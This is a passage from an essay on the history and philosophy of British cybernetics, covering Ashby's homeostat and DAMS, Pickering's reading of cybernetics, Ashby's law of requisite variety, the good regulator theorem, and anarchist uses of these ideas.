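Independent parts adapt quickly, but they cannot do tasks that require coordination. Ashby's example was a learner driver who can just about keep a car straight but veers towards the pavement when changing gear. A skilled driver can change gear without disturbing the steering, and can also coordinate the two when necessary. Ashby concluded that a brain needs parts that affect each other at some times and are independent at others. He called such a system multistable.

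### Turing's advice and the second machine

In November 1946 Turing wrote to Ashby about the ACE, a digital computer still being designed, and advised him to "do your experiments on the ACE, instead of building a special machine" (Turing, 1946). His reason, quoted in *The Action of the Brain* (Greif, 2018), was that the computer could model any other machine if given suitable instructions, so it could try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them as Ashby had described.

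Ashby came to agree that this was possible. In *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1948), he noted that the ACE could imitate the homeostat "if the operator knows the trick", and he later told Turing much the same in a letter that the Archives Hub catalogue summarises. But Greif argues that the best evidence for Ashby's model was that it could function in a real, changing environment. The glass fibre shows the advantage of a physical machine, because Ashby only had to attach it, whereas a programmer would first have had to work out its effect to simulate it. A computer, though, would have made larger networks much easier to try.

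In 1948 Ashby was confident that a larger machine would work. Pickering quotes him saying that a synthetic brain now required "little more than time and labour". By 1950 he was planning DAMS, the Dispersive and Multistable System, which he hoped would surprise even its designer. He connected the valves through neon lamps, which conduct only above a certain voltage. Below it, a lamp would cut one part of the machine off from another, so a part that had adapted could keep its settings while the rest went on changing.

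Ashby found the design too complicated to follow through, and decided in his journal to "throw the design to the winds, join all at random, and trust", which was consistent with his theory. The preface to *Design for a Brain* claims that a system assembled largely at random tends to organise itself into stability, most clearly when it has many variables. Shalizi's notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* objects to a later, more general version of this claim, that every isolated deterministic system moves towards equilibrium. Some chaotic systems that lose no energy pass through almost all their possible states and never settle.

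DAMS eventually had 100 valves, but it was already very hard to understand when it had ten. Ashby worked on it for about two years without getting the organised behaviour he wanted. ashby.info's *Other Index 4* reproduces his index cards on the machine. On one he called it too small to show multistability, and on another he recorded that he neglected it from March 1953 until August 1956. On a later card he wrote, "DAMS was built by an ignoramus". He had a good argument for why a large adaptive machine must be able to keep its partial successes, but DAMS did not show that he could build one.

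## Pickering's case for a science of the unknowable

Ashby built the homeostat as a model of the brain, and Pickering made it a model of the world. Pickering left particle physics in 1975 and went on to study how physicists work. His book *The Mangle of Practice* (1995) describes research as open-ended tinkering, in which scientists try something, run into resistance and adjust. He later gave several talks about Ashby, Beer and Pask before he worked out why they interested him. The homeostat was "a little engineering model" of the world that his own book had described. In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) and the papers around it, he developed this resemblance into an argument with four steps:

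1. Some systems, such as the brain and the economy, can always surprise us, however much we learn about them.
2. Nobody can master such a system by predicting it, so people have to cope with it as events happen.
3. British cybernetic machines coped with their surroundings by acting and reacting, without a description of the world to consult.
4. These machines therefore display a different picture of the world from that of physics, and a different way of living in it.

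### Systems that can always surprise us

The idea of a system that cannot be mastered comes from Beer, who sorted systems into three classes in 1959. He classed window catches, billiards and coin tossing as simple, and digital computers, the planets and industrial profits as complex. Only the economy, the brain and the company were exceedingly complex. According to Pickering, Beer thought science could in principle know and predict the systems in the first two classes.

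Being unpredictable does not by itself put a system in Beer's top class. Nobody can reliably call the next toss of a coin, but in a thousand tosses the number of heads will almost always fall between 450 and 550. A company has no such fixed odds, because its customers and competitors keep changing what they do. Wiener's predictor had the same trouble with pilots, who also kept changing what they did.

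Beer wrote that it "does not seem reasonable to imagine" that anyone will ever fully describe the economy. This is a judgement about what people are likely to achieve, and he added that his three classes shade into one another. Pickering goes further and calls such systems unknowable in principle. Examples can't establish that, because someone may yet understand a system that has surprised everyone so far. But the argument about coping needs only Beer's weaker claim, since managers have to make decisions now, even if economists will be able to explain the economy in a hundred years.

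### Acting without a description

Beer compared most companies to a driver speeding down a motorway while looking only in the rear-view mirror. Pickering concludes that no amount of stored information can prepare anyone for genuine novelty. This is true almost by definition, but most surprises are only partly new. A driver who has studied the map still has to watch the road, but will cope better with a closed junction than one who has not.

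Pickering calls a machine or a science representational if it works from a picture or description of the world, and performative if it works by acting and reacting. He uses the orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, as the emblem of the representational kind and the homeostat as the emblem of the performative kind. In his chapter of Hui's collection, he quotes Ashby's remark from 1948 that the brain "is not a thinking machine, it is an acting machine". Walter's tortoises, which had no map, are another example of performative machines.

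The homeostat's surroundings, however, were usually other homeostats that Ashby had wired himself. The machine had no description of them, but Ashby could have drawn their complete circuit diagram. DAMS was a better example of a system that its own designer did not understand, and he never got it to do what he wanted. Ashby's machines therefore show that a device can adapt to surroundings it has no description of, if those surroundings are simple and stable enough to search by trial and error, but not that any part of the world is beyond description.

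Acting is also less distinct from describing than it seems. An engineer who knew the homeostat's circuit could have inferred something about Ashby's glass fibre from the settings that worked only with the fibre in place, even though nobody had put a description of it there. Ashby later helped to prove a theorem that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. *Cybernetics in Action* questions the strict opposition on the more general ground that there can be rationality in doing.

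Pickering's view is milder than his slogans. In his 2003 interview, an audience member pointed out that he was using words to argue against representation. Pickering answered that he had never wanted to abolish representation and objected only to treating it as a self-contained activity, when people make descriptions in the course of doing other things.

### Theatre, dance and the nonmodern

Pickering calls machines like the homeostat "ontological theatre", meaning that they act out a picture of the world for an audience. His standard example is several homeostats wired together, which adjust to one another without an overall plan until they are all stable. In a lecture that starts from the homeostat, he also presents the cybernetic projects as possible models for future practice. However, a demonstration like this can make a picture of the world vivid without giving any evidence that it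 is true.

The "dance of agency" is the back-and-forth in which people and things act and respond in turn. The internal settings of Pask's Musicolour shifted during a performance, so the musician could not learn a fixed rule for how the lights would respond. If the musician repeated a phrase too often, the lights stopped responding and the musician had to try something else. Pask said the machine "got bored". Pickering (2023) separates a minimal sense of agency from richer ones that involve having goals or adapting, so the word "agency" need not imply that the lights wanted anything.

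Pickering's essay *Ontological Theatre: Gordon Pask, Cybernetics, and the Arts* contrasts a modern view of the world with a "nonmodern" one. In the modern view, knowing, controlling humans face a passive, static world through their representations of it. In the nonmodern view, humans and things are both lively systems that act on one another. Pickering uses Piet Mondrian's painting to illustrate the modern view, with a detached person dominating the material. Willem de Kooning is his nonmodern example, because de Kooning searched by trial and error and something new emerged between him and the paint.

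Someone at the 2003 interview objected that people cannot simply choose an ontology. Pickering replied by distinguishing what the world is like from what people imagine it to be like. He thinks the world is always nonmodern and that physicists take part in the dance of agency as much as anyone, although they do not describe their work that way. On this view, an orrery and a homeostat belong to the same world, but they may encourage different habits of thought in the people who build and watch them.

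### How much of cybernetics fits

In *Pickering's Cybernetics*, a talk at a Cybernetics Society conference, Pickering (2025) called his search for a common essence in the cyberneticians' writings a mad project and a mistake. He said each of them was doing his own thing, so he "made up" a story about what they had in common, and the story covers only some of their work. He acknowledged that none of them stated it explicitly or even used the word "ontology". He also chose his subjects partly by taste, because he got no joy from Wiener's books and found McCulloch baffling.

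Pickering's story could still be true of the machines, because a machine can work in a way that its builder never put into words. To establish this, historians need to show only that the machines did what Pickering describes and that rival machines worked differently. But because he put the story together afterwards, we cannot learn from it what British cyberneticians believed or what most cyberneticians were doing.

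In *Is the Network a Brain?*, a review of the 2010 book, Jonathan Goodwin observes that the British tradition had relatively little influence within cybernetics. This supports a common suspicion that Pickering treats a few eccentrics as representative of a whole field. His best reply, in the chapter for Hui, relies on a survey from the time, Pierre de Latil's *Thinking by Machine* (1956), which lists four pioneers of cybernetics: Wiener, McCulloch, Walter and Ashby. Two of the four were English, and all but Wiener studied the brain.

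Beer was also an insider. Pickering quotes Beer's account of meeting Wiener in May 1960, when Wiener "almost vaulted over his desk to embrace me" and credited Beer's lectures and writing with much of his own growing reputation in Europe. But Beer called Wiener his "great hero" and had discovered that he was a cybernetician by reading Wiener's book. The central place of the British in the field makes it harder to separate their cybernetics from Wiener's.

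In The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*, a 2022 interview with the writer Evgeny Morozov, Pickering distinguishes the two traditions by their typical machines. The American machine was something like a thermostat, which suppresses variations, and the British machine was the homeostat, which experiments. In an earlier paper, Pickering had called the homeostat "a device for staying the same". Both descriptions are accurate because the homeostat experimented in order to stay the same, so the two machines differ more in method than in purpose.

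### Models, computers and rewards

Ashby set out to model the brain, and Beer's team in Chile wrote a program to simulate the national economy. These projects are surprising from people who thought the world unknowable, because anyone who models a whole brain or a whole economy seems to want a god's view of it. Pickering attributes that ambition to the modern sciences.

Pickering (2025), in *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene*, answers that models can be "revisable guides to seeing in the dark". Beer described plans and models as "continuously aborting", by which he meant that people should track how well their plans and models perform, and change or drop them when they go wrong. This fairly describes how Beer meant managers to use his models, but physicists revise their models too. The difference is that a physicist can often wait for a better model, whereas a manager has to act with the one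 available. Pickering's reply also does not cover every cybernetic ambition, since Beer at first hoped to run a factory without any managers.

Goodwin summarises a different objection from the historian of economics Philip Mirowski, whose review accused Pickering of ignoring the computer, which Mirowski regards as the emblem of the cybernetic worldview. *Cybernetics in Action* also notes that the book omits computer science, and suggests that Pickering did this deliberately. On this reading, the book is a history of stranger machines that might have given us a different present if they had attracted as much money as digital computers did.

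In the chapter for Hui, Pickering sums up the contrast as "ponds vs chips". Beer had tried to use a pond as the brain of a factory because a pond's ecosystem adapts without a program, while a conventional computer needs exact instructions. But Pickering admits that cybernetic robots used many of the same components as AI robots, and concludes that the arrangement of the parts matters as well as the parts themselves.

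This is his best answer to Mirowski, but it gives the computer a place on the cybernetic side. Pickering says that Walter's tortoises inspired the tradition of robotics that Rodney Brooks reinvented at MIT in the 1980s, and Brooks's robots ran on computer chips. Turing had also told Ashby that a digital computer could do the homeostat's job. If a computer can work in what Pickering calls a performative way, leaving it out makes cybernetics look more different from ordinary computing than it was.

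Goodwin's own objection concerns behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied outward behaviour and how rewards and punishments shape it. Behaviourism strongly influenced early cybernetic work on the brain, while the computational theories of mind that Pickering associates with the scientific establishment grew out of an attack on behaviourism. Goodwin finds it peculiar that an offshoot of behaviourism inspired a counterculture devoted to freedom.

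Some of the British experiments strengthen this objection. Ashby trained the homeostat with punishments. Beer reported success in training young children to solve simultaneous equations through positive and negative feedback, without teaching them the mathematics. Pickering describes this as turning the children into a performative mathematical machine.

When critics bring up the military origins of cybernetics, Pickering replies that sciences "are not tainted forever by the moral circumstances of their birth" (quoted in *Cybernetics in Action*). That reply could also be used to defend behaviourism. His account of Beer and Pask provides a better one, because he says their cybernetics was always about systems that adapt to each other. A behaviourist sets the reward and changes only the animal, whereas the musician and Pask's Musicolour machine each changed what the other did.

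By this test, the children's lessons were closer to behaviourism than to conversation, unless the children could also change the experimenter's goals. Pickering also acknowledges that Ashby's understanding of clinical psychiatry was not symmetrical in this way. The reply therefore works for Musicolour, but Goodwin's point stands for some of the other work.

### Whether coping is better than mastering

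Even if people have to cope with the world rather than master it, they may not treat each other any better. In the 2003 interview, someone argued that people could use Pickering's picture of the world to dominate others. Pickering had just seen a US Defense Department website about "netcentric warfare", which aimed to keep everyone informed about everything everywhere, much as Beer had wanted to do for managers. He agreed that there was "nothing magically good about this ontology", but said that Beer had shown how to put it to democratic use.

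Morozov pressed the same point in The Santiago Boys interview. He said that a company that pollutes is also acting in the world, and that it might use cybernetic methods to get round the law. He asked whether we need some standard for judging what such methods are used for. Pickering was not sure that we do. He said that cybernetics gives people more ways to organise themselves, including collective decisions made from the ground up.

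In 2003, Pickering said that what counts as better is whatever emerges from experiment. Nobody at the start of the 1960s could have imagined Jimi Hendrix's guitar sound, and they had no standard by which to tell that it would be good. Pickering's view is plausible for music, because people who dislike the result can stop listening. But people who live downstream of a polluting factory have no such choice, and they need a standard by which to object to what has emerged. The homeostat cannot supply one, because Ashby set the limits it worked to.

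Spreading decisions through an organisation does not solve the problem either. Goodwin mentions Alexander Galloway's "reticular fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a decentralised organisation must be less repressive than a hierarchy. Pickering's picture of the world gives people a reason to experiment and expect surprises, but to show that experimenting this way would also be kinder, he needs a separate argument about who sets the limits and who can refuse them.

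### From machines to rivers

In a 2014 keynote at a conference on Wiener, Pickering proposed reviving the Macy conferences around the idea of unknowability, and summed up his position as "Grace vs coercion". He has since turned from cybernetic machines to the environment. In *Acting with the World*, Pickering (2025) distinguishes acting on nature, which means imposing a plan on it, from acting with it, which means finding out how it tends to behave and fitting in with that. He calls acting on nature "enframing", Heidegger's word for treating the world as a stock of resources.

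His main example is the Colorado River. Glen Canyon Dam, completed in 1963, generated electricity as planned but held back the sediment that had maintained the sandbanks downstream. The banks eroded, and native plants and fish came under threat. In 1983 the reservoir nearly overflowed, so the engineers released a large amount of water, and the flood happened to rebuild the sandbanks.

The banks soon eroded again, but the accident led to a programme of deliberate floods. As Pickering describes it, the operators release water, monitor the effects downstream and adjust the next flood. They found that floods worked better when heavy rain had filled two tributaries, the Paria and the Little Colorado, with extra sediment. The operators have to keep repeating the floods because the banks still erode in between.

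This is steering, or control by continual correction. It is good evidence that people can manage a river without being able to calculate everything it will do, but it is less like a dance between equals than Pickering suggests. People decided which sandbanks and species to restore, and they control the floodgates. The river affects the result, but it has no veto like the one Beer gave planners and managers over each other's proposals. The programme also uses scientific monitoring and models, though Pickering gives science at most a supporting role.

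In his other cases, people also adjust to nature while pursuing their own purposes. Dutch engineers moved dykes back from the Rhine so that the land could absorb minor floods, and farmers there live in houses on raised platforms. Aboriginal Australians lit frequent small fires, which prevented larger ones and encouraged the animals and plants they wanted. In Japan after the Second World War, Masanobu Fukuoka experimented for years with straw, clover and sowing times until he could grow crops without ploughing or chemicals.

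Pickering now says explicitly that ordinary control often works. He takes this concession from a 1967 talk by Bateson, who called modern medicine a "bag of tricks" but allowed that some of the tricks were very valuable. Antibiotics, for example, treat infections. Pickering objects that such tricks have side effects. The pesticide DDT killed insects as intended but also killed songbirds. He concludes that environmental disasters are a necessary part of our mastery of nature.

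The examples show that harmful side effects are common, which is a weaker claim. If every action on an exceedingly complex system can have unexpected results, so can an artificial flood. Pickering's cases therefore support watching for side effects and stopping or adjusting when they appear, which someone who uses a pesticide can also do.

Pickering has also changed his mind about cybernetics. In his 2010 book he went out of his way to rebut the charge that it was a science of policing. By 2025 he wondered whether he should have bothered, because the Cybernetics Society had begun its latest attempt to popularise the subject with talks on policing the internet. He accepted that cybernetics "can be police-science", but insisted that it can also be critical and constructive. He was no longer sure that it could unite the philosophers, artists, roboticists and Buddhists he wanted in one movement,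 which he suggested calling "Beyond Cybernetics" or "Another Future".

Most of the people in Pickering's new examples were not cyberneticians, so his practical proposal now depends much less on the history of cybernetics. If historians rejected everything he has written about Ashby and Beer, the floods on the Colorado would still be an example of acting with nature. But for the same reason, the floods are not evidence of what kind of science cybernetics was.

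## The law of requisite variety and two meanings of control

The word "control" has always covered both steering and commanding. The engineers who flood the Colorado steer the river by adjusting each flood and command it by choosing what the floods are for. Pickering and his critics can therefore both talk about cybernetic "control" and mean different things.

Wiener named cybernetics after the Greek *kubernetes*, or steersman, which also gave English the word "governor" by way of Latin. A steersman corrects for wind and current, but someone also chooses the ship's destination. Plato compared governing a city to steering a ship. Thomas Swann writes in the Institute for Anarchist Studies' *Anarchist Cybernetics* that Plato wanted an enlightened pilot, a philosopher-king, rather than a democracy. Early in the nineteenth century, the French physicist André-Marie Ampère called the science of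 government *la cybernétique*. Wiener learned this only after choosing the word himself.

A governor can also be a machine. James Watt's governor had weights that spun with a steam engine. As the engine sped up, the weights swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve, which slowed the engine. Grey Walter (1963) observed in *The Development and Significance of Cybernetics* that when an engine has a governor, its speed controls its speed. In a lavatory cistern, the float controls the water level and the water level moves the float. Walter thought we can tell which of the two is the regulator only if we know what the cistern is for. Similarly, Watt's governor held the engine at a steady speed, but the engine's owner chose that speed.

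Wiener uses both senses of control within a single chapter. He wrote that controlling another person means sending a message "in the imperative mood" and watching for replies that show whether the person has understood and obeyed, which is command checked by feedback. A few pages later he described driving a car, which is steering and requires no obedience. If the car swerves too far to the right, he pulls it to the left. Because he responds to what the car actually does, he can drive a light Austin or a heavy truck without learning separate habits for each.

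In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby called cybernetics the art of "steermanship" and separated two ideas that Wiener had treated as one. Regulation means keeping an outcome within limits despite disturbances, and control means deciding what the outcome will be. Ashby first proved a theorem about regulation, then showed what it implied for control.

### Six disturbances and two responses

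Ashby described regulation as a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. D moves first, then R sees the move and replies, and a table gives the outcome for each pair of moves. The table stands for the part of the world that the regulator has to take as given.

Suppose a hut with thin walls is the same temperature as the air outside unless a regulator turns on a heater, which adds 9 degrees. The air outside can be at any of six temperatures, and the regulator can only switch the heater on or off.

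| Outside | Heater off | Heater on | Regulator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 3°C | 12°C | on: 12°C |
| 6°C | 6°C | 15°C | on: 15°C |
| 9°C | 9°C | 18°C | on: 18°C |
| 12°C | 12°C | 21°C | off: 12°C |
| 15°C | 15°C | 24°C | off: 15°C |
| 18°C | 18°C | 27°C | off: 18°C |

The regulator has cut six possible indoor temperatures to three, and no other choice of replies can cut them further. With the heater off, each outside temperature produces a different indoor temperature, and the same is true with the heater on. Two outside temperatures can therefore lead to the same indoor temperature only if the regulator replies differently to each. It has only two replies, so at most two outside temperatures can share an outcome, and six disturbances leave at least 6 ÷ 2 = 3 outcomes.

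Ashby's general result is that *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes, provided that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. A heater that could add 0, 6 or 12 degrees would keep the hut at either 15°C or 18°C. One with six settings, from 0 to 15 degrees in steps of three, could keep it at 18°C every day.

Variety is the number of distinguishable states, and Ashby usually measured it by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

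*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

In bits (logarithms to base 2), the six temperatures have a variety of 2.58 and the heater's two positions have a variety of 1. The difference is 1.58, the logarithm of 3, and the heater cannot reduce the variety of outcomes below it. This limit is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby also put as "only variety can destroy variety".

The result depends on the assumption that no outcome repeats under the same response. In many real cases some outcomes do repeat, because a passive barrier blocks part of the disturbance. Ashby's example is the tortoise's shell, which reduces many different blows and bites to much the same slight effect on the animal inside. He contrasted it with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry every thrust. If each outcome can appear up to *k* times under the same response, the minimum falls by a further log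 *k*. For a hut with better walls and *k* = 2, the minimum would be 6 ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.5, which means at least two outcomes.

The law gives only a minimum. A heater that added 1 degree instead of 9 would still have two positions, but the hut would have six possible temperatures whatever the regulator did. A regulator needs the right responses as well as enough of them, and it needs information about the disturbance in time to select one.

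People often quote the law in a stronger form than Ashby proved. In The Santiago Boys interview, Pickering says that a controller must have as much variety as the system it controls. This is true only if a single outcome is acceptable. If the people in the hut accept anything from 12°C to 18°C, two responses are enough for six disturbances. The variety a regulator needs therefore depends partly on which differences somebody cares about.

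Ashby stressed that no invention could overturn the law, because it concerns possible arrangements in a table and "owes nothing to experiment". He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. Shalizi's notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* describes it as a very simple theorem of information theory with truly profound consequences. Ashby later found the connection with information theory and set it out in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958). The American engineer Claude Shannon had proved that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information it can carry. In Ashby's law, the disturbance corresponds to the noise and the regulator to the correction channel.

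### A limit on rulers or advice to them

One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general who faces an army of ten divisions. Each division can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or 10 million in total. The general has ten signallers, who can each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. Together they can send him 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of the enemy's variety. Even if he knew everything, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day, so he could not match every enemy move with a response of his own, however clever he was.

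On the adaptation reading, the law's main lesson is that nobody can master a whole economy from the centre, because a ruler or a planning office faces more variety than it can take in. Beer designed his organisations with this in mind. One of Ashby's aphorisms, in a collection published by the Cybernetics Society, supports the same view: "Man adapts by conquering the reducible, the irreducible is impregnable."

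But the subtraction is equally useful to a ruler. A ruler who finds the outcomes too varied can enlarge the controller's powers, with more informers, clerks and sensors, or reduce the variety of the people under control. If the air outside the hut were only ever at 9°C or 18°C, the simple on-off heater would keep the hut at 18°C every day. Nobody can control the weather, but a prison governor can lock doors and impose a timetable so that a few guards can manage many prisoners. Swann mentions two recent writers on mutual aid, John Preston and Rhiannon Firth, who associate cybernetics with "authoritarianism and top-down control". They have some grounds for this, since the law explains why an official with few resources would want everyone to behave alike.

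According to the Cybernetics Society, Ashby wrote that variety can "destroy" variety, but people usually say that it "absorbs" variety. A manager might absorb variety by hiring more staff to deal with unusual requests, or destroy it by refusing all requests that do not fit the form. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and it applies equally to a railway timetable, which most passengers are glad of, and to a prison timetable. To object to one timetable and not the other, we have to ask who agreed to it and who benefits.

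### How steering serves command

Ashby also applied the law to a dictator. He held that Hitler's control over Germany, though commonly called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more" as far as regulation went. He added that this claim would have to be tested in the future, and that its chief virtue for now was its exactness.

His next few paragraphs give a reason to doubt that it tells us much about dictators. He returns to the first table in his chapter, in which D chooses a number, R replies with a Greek letter, and the outcome is *a*, *b* or *c*.

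| D's move | R replies α | R replies β | R replies γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

R can always get *a*, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R can also always get *b*, by answering with α, γ and β, or *c*, with γ, β and α. Ashby then added a controller, C, who names the target and whom R must obey. Because R can regulate perfectly, C has complete control over the outcome. If C asks for *b*, the outcome is *b* whatever D does, and if C asks for *a*, then *b*, then *a* again, the outcomes follow that sequence.

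C only has to choose one of three targets, and R matches responses to disturbances. C does not have to know what D did, or even that there was a disturbance. In the hut, the person who sets a thermostat to 18°C can ignore the weather because the regulator deals with it. Without the regulator, they would get 18°C only on some days. Ashby concluded that control may depend on regulation, so the better a system is at steering, the more a commander can do with it.

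This changes how we should read the remark about Hitler, because he did not regulate Germany alone. Ministries, police and soldiers handled the details, and their combined variety was far greater than one man's. On Ashby's account, a dictator with capable and obedient subordinates needs only enough variety to tell them what he wants. The law therefore limits how much a person can manage directly, but not how much they can command through others.

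Ashby stipulated that R obeys. Human subordinates have purposes of their own, so a commander has to find out what they are doing, which is why Wiener included the returning message in his definition of control. Walter made a similar point about dictatorship, which he regarded as a feedback system in which spies, rather than an elected assembly, report popular feeling. He thought this system could be stable as long as the political police only sampled opinion. Once they began arresting and executing people for their opinions, he argued, they destroyed the regime's source of information and the system became explosive. The danger he described comes from bad feedback rather than from tyranny as such, and he advised the autocrat to listen for "dreams and whispers".

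Feedback also has a built-in weakness. A thermostat responds only to changes in temperature, so if it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would receive no information about the disturbances. Ashby concluded that a regulator that works from its own errors can never be perfect. It needs small errors to prevent large ones, and a commander who relies on such a regulator has to accept the small ones.

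Ashby did not ask whether C ought to be in command. Throughout the book he assumed that "outside considerations" had already fixed the goal, as a cat has to keep dry and a fish has to keep wet. In another aphorism, he wrote that a computer "knows no ethics, only its set goal". His purpose was humane, and he wrote in the preface that he wanted to learn how to restore normal function to a sick patient. Whether the doctor or the patient is C hardly matters when both want the same recovery, but it matters a great deal in a psychiatric hospital, where they may disagree about what counts as recovery.

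### Whether a good regulator must be a model

In The Santiago Boys interview, Pickering says the homeostat "had no representations inside it", and much of his argument depends on this claim. In 1970, fourteen years after Ashby's *Introduction*, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant published a theorem that appears to contradict it. They wrote in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that model-making had been optional and was now compulsory.

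They began with the possible states of a system, the possible actions of a regulator, and a table that gives an outcome *z* for each pair. They assumed that each state of the system occurs with a fixed probability, and that the regulator's action can depend on the state. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more evenly spread. The best regulator is the one that makes *H* as small as possible.

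To prove this, suppose that whenever it is 9°C outside, the regulator tosses a coin to decide whether to turn on the heater, so the hut ends up at either 9°C or 18°C. If 18°C is already the more common result over the year, always turning the heater on would make the results less evenly spread, and *H* would fall. So a regulator that tosses a coin between different outcomes cannot be the best. If two actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator loses nothing by dropping one of them. This leaves a rule that gives exactly one action for each state of the system. Mathematicians call such a rule a mapping, which is all Conant and Ashby meant by a model.

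For the heater with six settings, the rule is to add 18 minus the outside temperature. An engineer could infer the outside temperature from the setting, so it is natural to call the rule a model. For the on-off heater, the rule is "on" at 3, 6 or 9 degrees and "off" otherwise, which distinguishes only cold days from mild ones. If a hut stayed at 18°C without heating, the simplest regulator would always leave the heater off. That regulator also satisfies the theorem, although it contains no information about the weather.

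The theorem is thus much weaker than its title. In their summary, Conant and Ashby concluded that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment, but the proof does not involve learning or memory. It starts from a regulator whose action can already depend on the state of the system, and shows that the best such regulator does not need to act at random. Low entropy also does not guarantee a good result, since a hut that was always at −5°C would score as well as one that was always at 18°C.

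Conant and Ashby saw some of these difficulties. They remarked that "isomorphism" seemed to have as many definitions as "model", so someone could make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions. They also accepted that a regulator could be equally successful without being a model, if it was more complicated than necessary. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, has since reassessed their paper in light of advances in nonlinear dynamics and information theory, and regards today's research on complex systems as a revival of Wiener's cybernetics.

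The theorem does not refute Pickering. A fixed rule that links states to actions is not a representation in his sense, because the machine does not work out what to do from a picture, as a conventional robot does. The homeostat stopped at the first setting that worked, so it was not the best possible regulator. The theorem also assumes fixed probabilities, which excludes the cases that matter most to Pickering. Conant and Ashby allowed the probabilities to change slowly if the model changed with them, but Beer's exceedingly complex systems have no fixed probabilities and may change quickly.

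The paper is better evidence of what Ashby thought than of how machines work. By 1970 he and Conant were calling regulation by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method". Their example was a cow in an icy wind. Its skin detects the cold air, and its temperature rises before it has had time to fall. If the cow had to wait for its blood to cool before producing more heat, its temperature would always drop first. In an aphorism, Ashby called a machine controlled by its errors "a brain without eyes". The homeostat was such a machine, and Pickering admires it for managing without foresight, but Ashby came to think that foresight was better wherever an animal or an engineer could have it.

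### Anarchists and the brain without a boss

Walter's article, published in the March 1963 issue of the British magazine *Anarchy*, ends by comparing brains and societies. "We find no boss in the brain," he wrote, and he thought our brains illustrated the "capacity and limitations" of an anarcho-syndicalist community, in which groups of workers run their own affairs without a state. Swann draws from the article the principle that people should make decisions at the most local level possible. Most of what Walter wrote about politics, though, concerns dictators and elections, and he admired how the American constitution times elections to damp violent swings of policy.

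Ashby would have accepted part of the comparison. He wrote on one of his cards, "The brain has no brain inside to guide it." But on another, addressed to sociologists, he wrote that the brain "uses compulsion throughout". A nerve cell cannot refuse to fire or move to another brain. The brain's lack of a boss therefore shows that a complicated system can work without a central commander, but not whether its parts are free.

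John McEwan, a computer programmer, replied to Walter with a letter and then with a fuller argument in the September issue, *Anarchism and the Cybernetics of Self-Organising Systems* (McEwan, 1963). He drew on lectures that Beer and Pask had given in Salford, and based his case against hierarchy on requisite variety. He repeated Beer's joke about a Martian who studies a large company's organisation chart and concludes that the people at the top must have heads yards wide. Since they do not, McEwan reasoned, the company survives because workers lower down quietly arrange things for themselves. His best evidence was working to rule, a form of protest in which workers do only what the official instructions require. The result comes close to chaos, which suggests that the instructions had never been enough.

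McEwan also described an experiment in which Pask put people in separate cubicles and asked them to agree on the position of an aircraft from unreliable messages. A computer gave them a kind of money they could spend to control who communicated with whom. Some groups assigned fixed roles and adopted standard procedures. Their performance rose, levelled off, and then dropped sharply when the operator introduced something new, such as false information. McEwan saw this as evidence against institutions in general, though he reported that Pask did not yet have enough data to generalise.

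McEwan knew that the computer might look like an authoritarian "guiding hand". He answered that it only did what the job itself does in a real workshop, where everyone can see whether the work is going well. But the group still had a C, even without a leader, because somebody had decided that it should locate aircraft and had programmed the computer to reward success.

The same gap weakens McEwan's use of the law. He granted that every society needs control in the sense of keeping important quantities within limits, and denied only that this requires a separate unit that everyone else obeys. This clearly distinguishes steering from command. The law supports him against managers who try to dictate every detail, but not against an owner who sets a target and lets the workers decide how to meet it, because the workers then supply all the variety the firm needs while the owner gets the benefit.

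Anarchists took up these ideas beyond the two articles. In 1966 the British anarchist Colin Ward cited cybernetic theory in an essay on organisation, and Duda, in *Cybernetics, Anarchism and Self-organisation*, traces the exchange between anarchism and cybernetics through other writers, including Paul Goodman and Gregory Bateson. McEwan was cautious about how large an unstructured group could be. He thought such a group could manage a complex, changing task such as improvising jazz only if it had about ten members, while some manual jobs allowed a hundred or even a thousand. He thought a larger society would need many overlapping groups. Pickering explains in The Santiago Boys interview that Beer took Ashby's waiting times for large homeostats as a warning against total freedom, and looked for ways to reduce variety without a hierarchy.

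Harry Baecker's *Homo Aedificans* (1963), published in the same issue as Walter's article, was much blunter. It argued that people who want cars must accept a rule of the road and enforce it, because drivers cannot each choose a side. Drivers could agree on such a rule without a leader, and it would reduce the variety of traffic for everyone's benefit. But Baecker did not think agreement would always be enough. Whatever people believe about the common ownership of land, he wrote, they cannot wander at will across an airfield, and if necessary someone must shoot them before they endanger a landing airliner.

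## British cybernetics in the mental hospital

Apart from his army service, Ashby worked in mental hospitals from 1930 to 1959. His daughter Jill writes that he began as a psychiatrist in Hertfordshire, moved to laboratory work at St Andrew's in Northampton in 1936, and joined Barnwood House in 1947 to study the enzymes involved in electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which passes a current through the patient's brain to cause a seizure. According to Jill, Barnwood House was the first British hospital to introduce ECT, in 1939, and leucotomy, in 1941. In a leucotomy, or lobotomy, a surgeon cuts some of the connections to the front of the brain.

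Walter worked 30 miles away at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, under Frederick Golla. In 1939 Walter, Golla and G. W. T. H. Fleming, the superintendent of Barnwood House, published an early British report on ECT for schizophrenia in the *Lancet*. Ashby usually spent his Thursdays with Golla and Walter.

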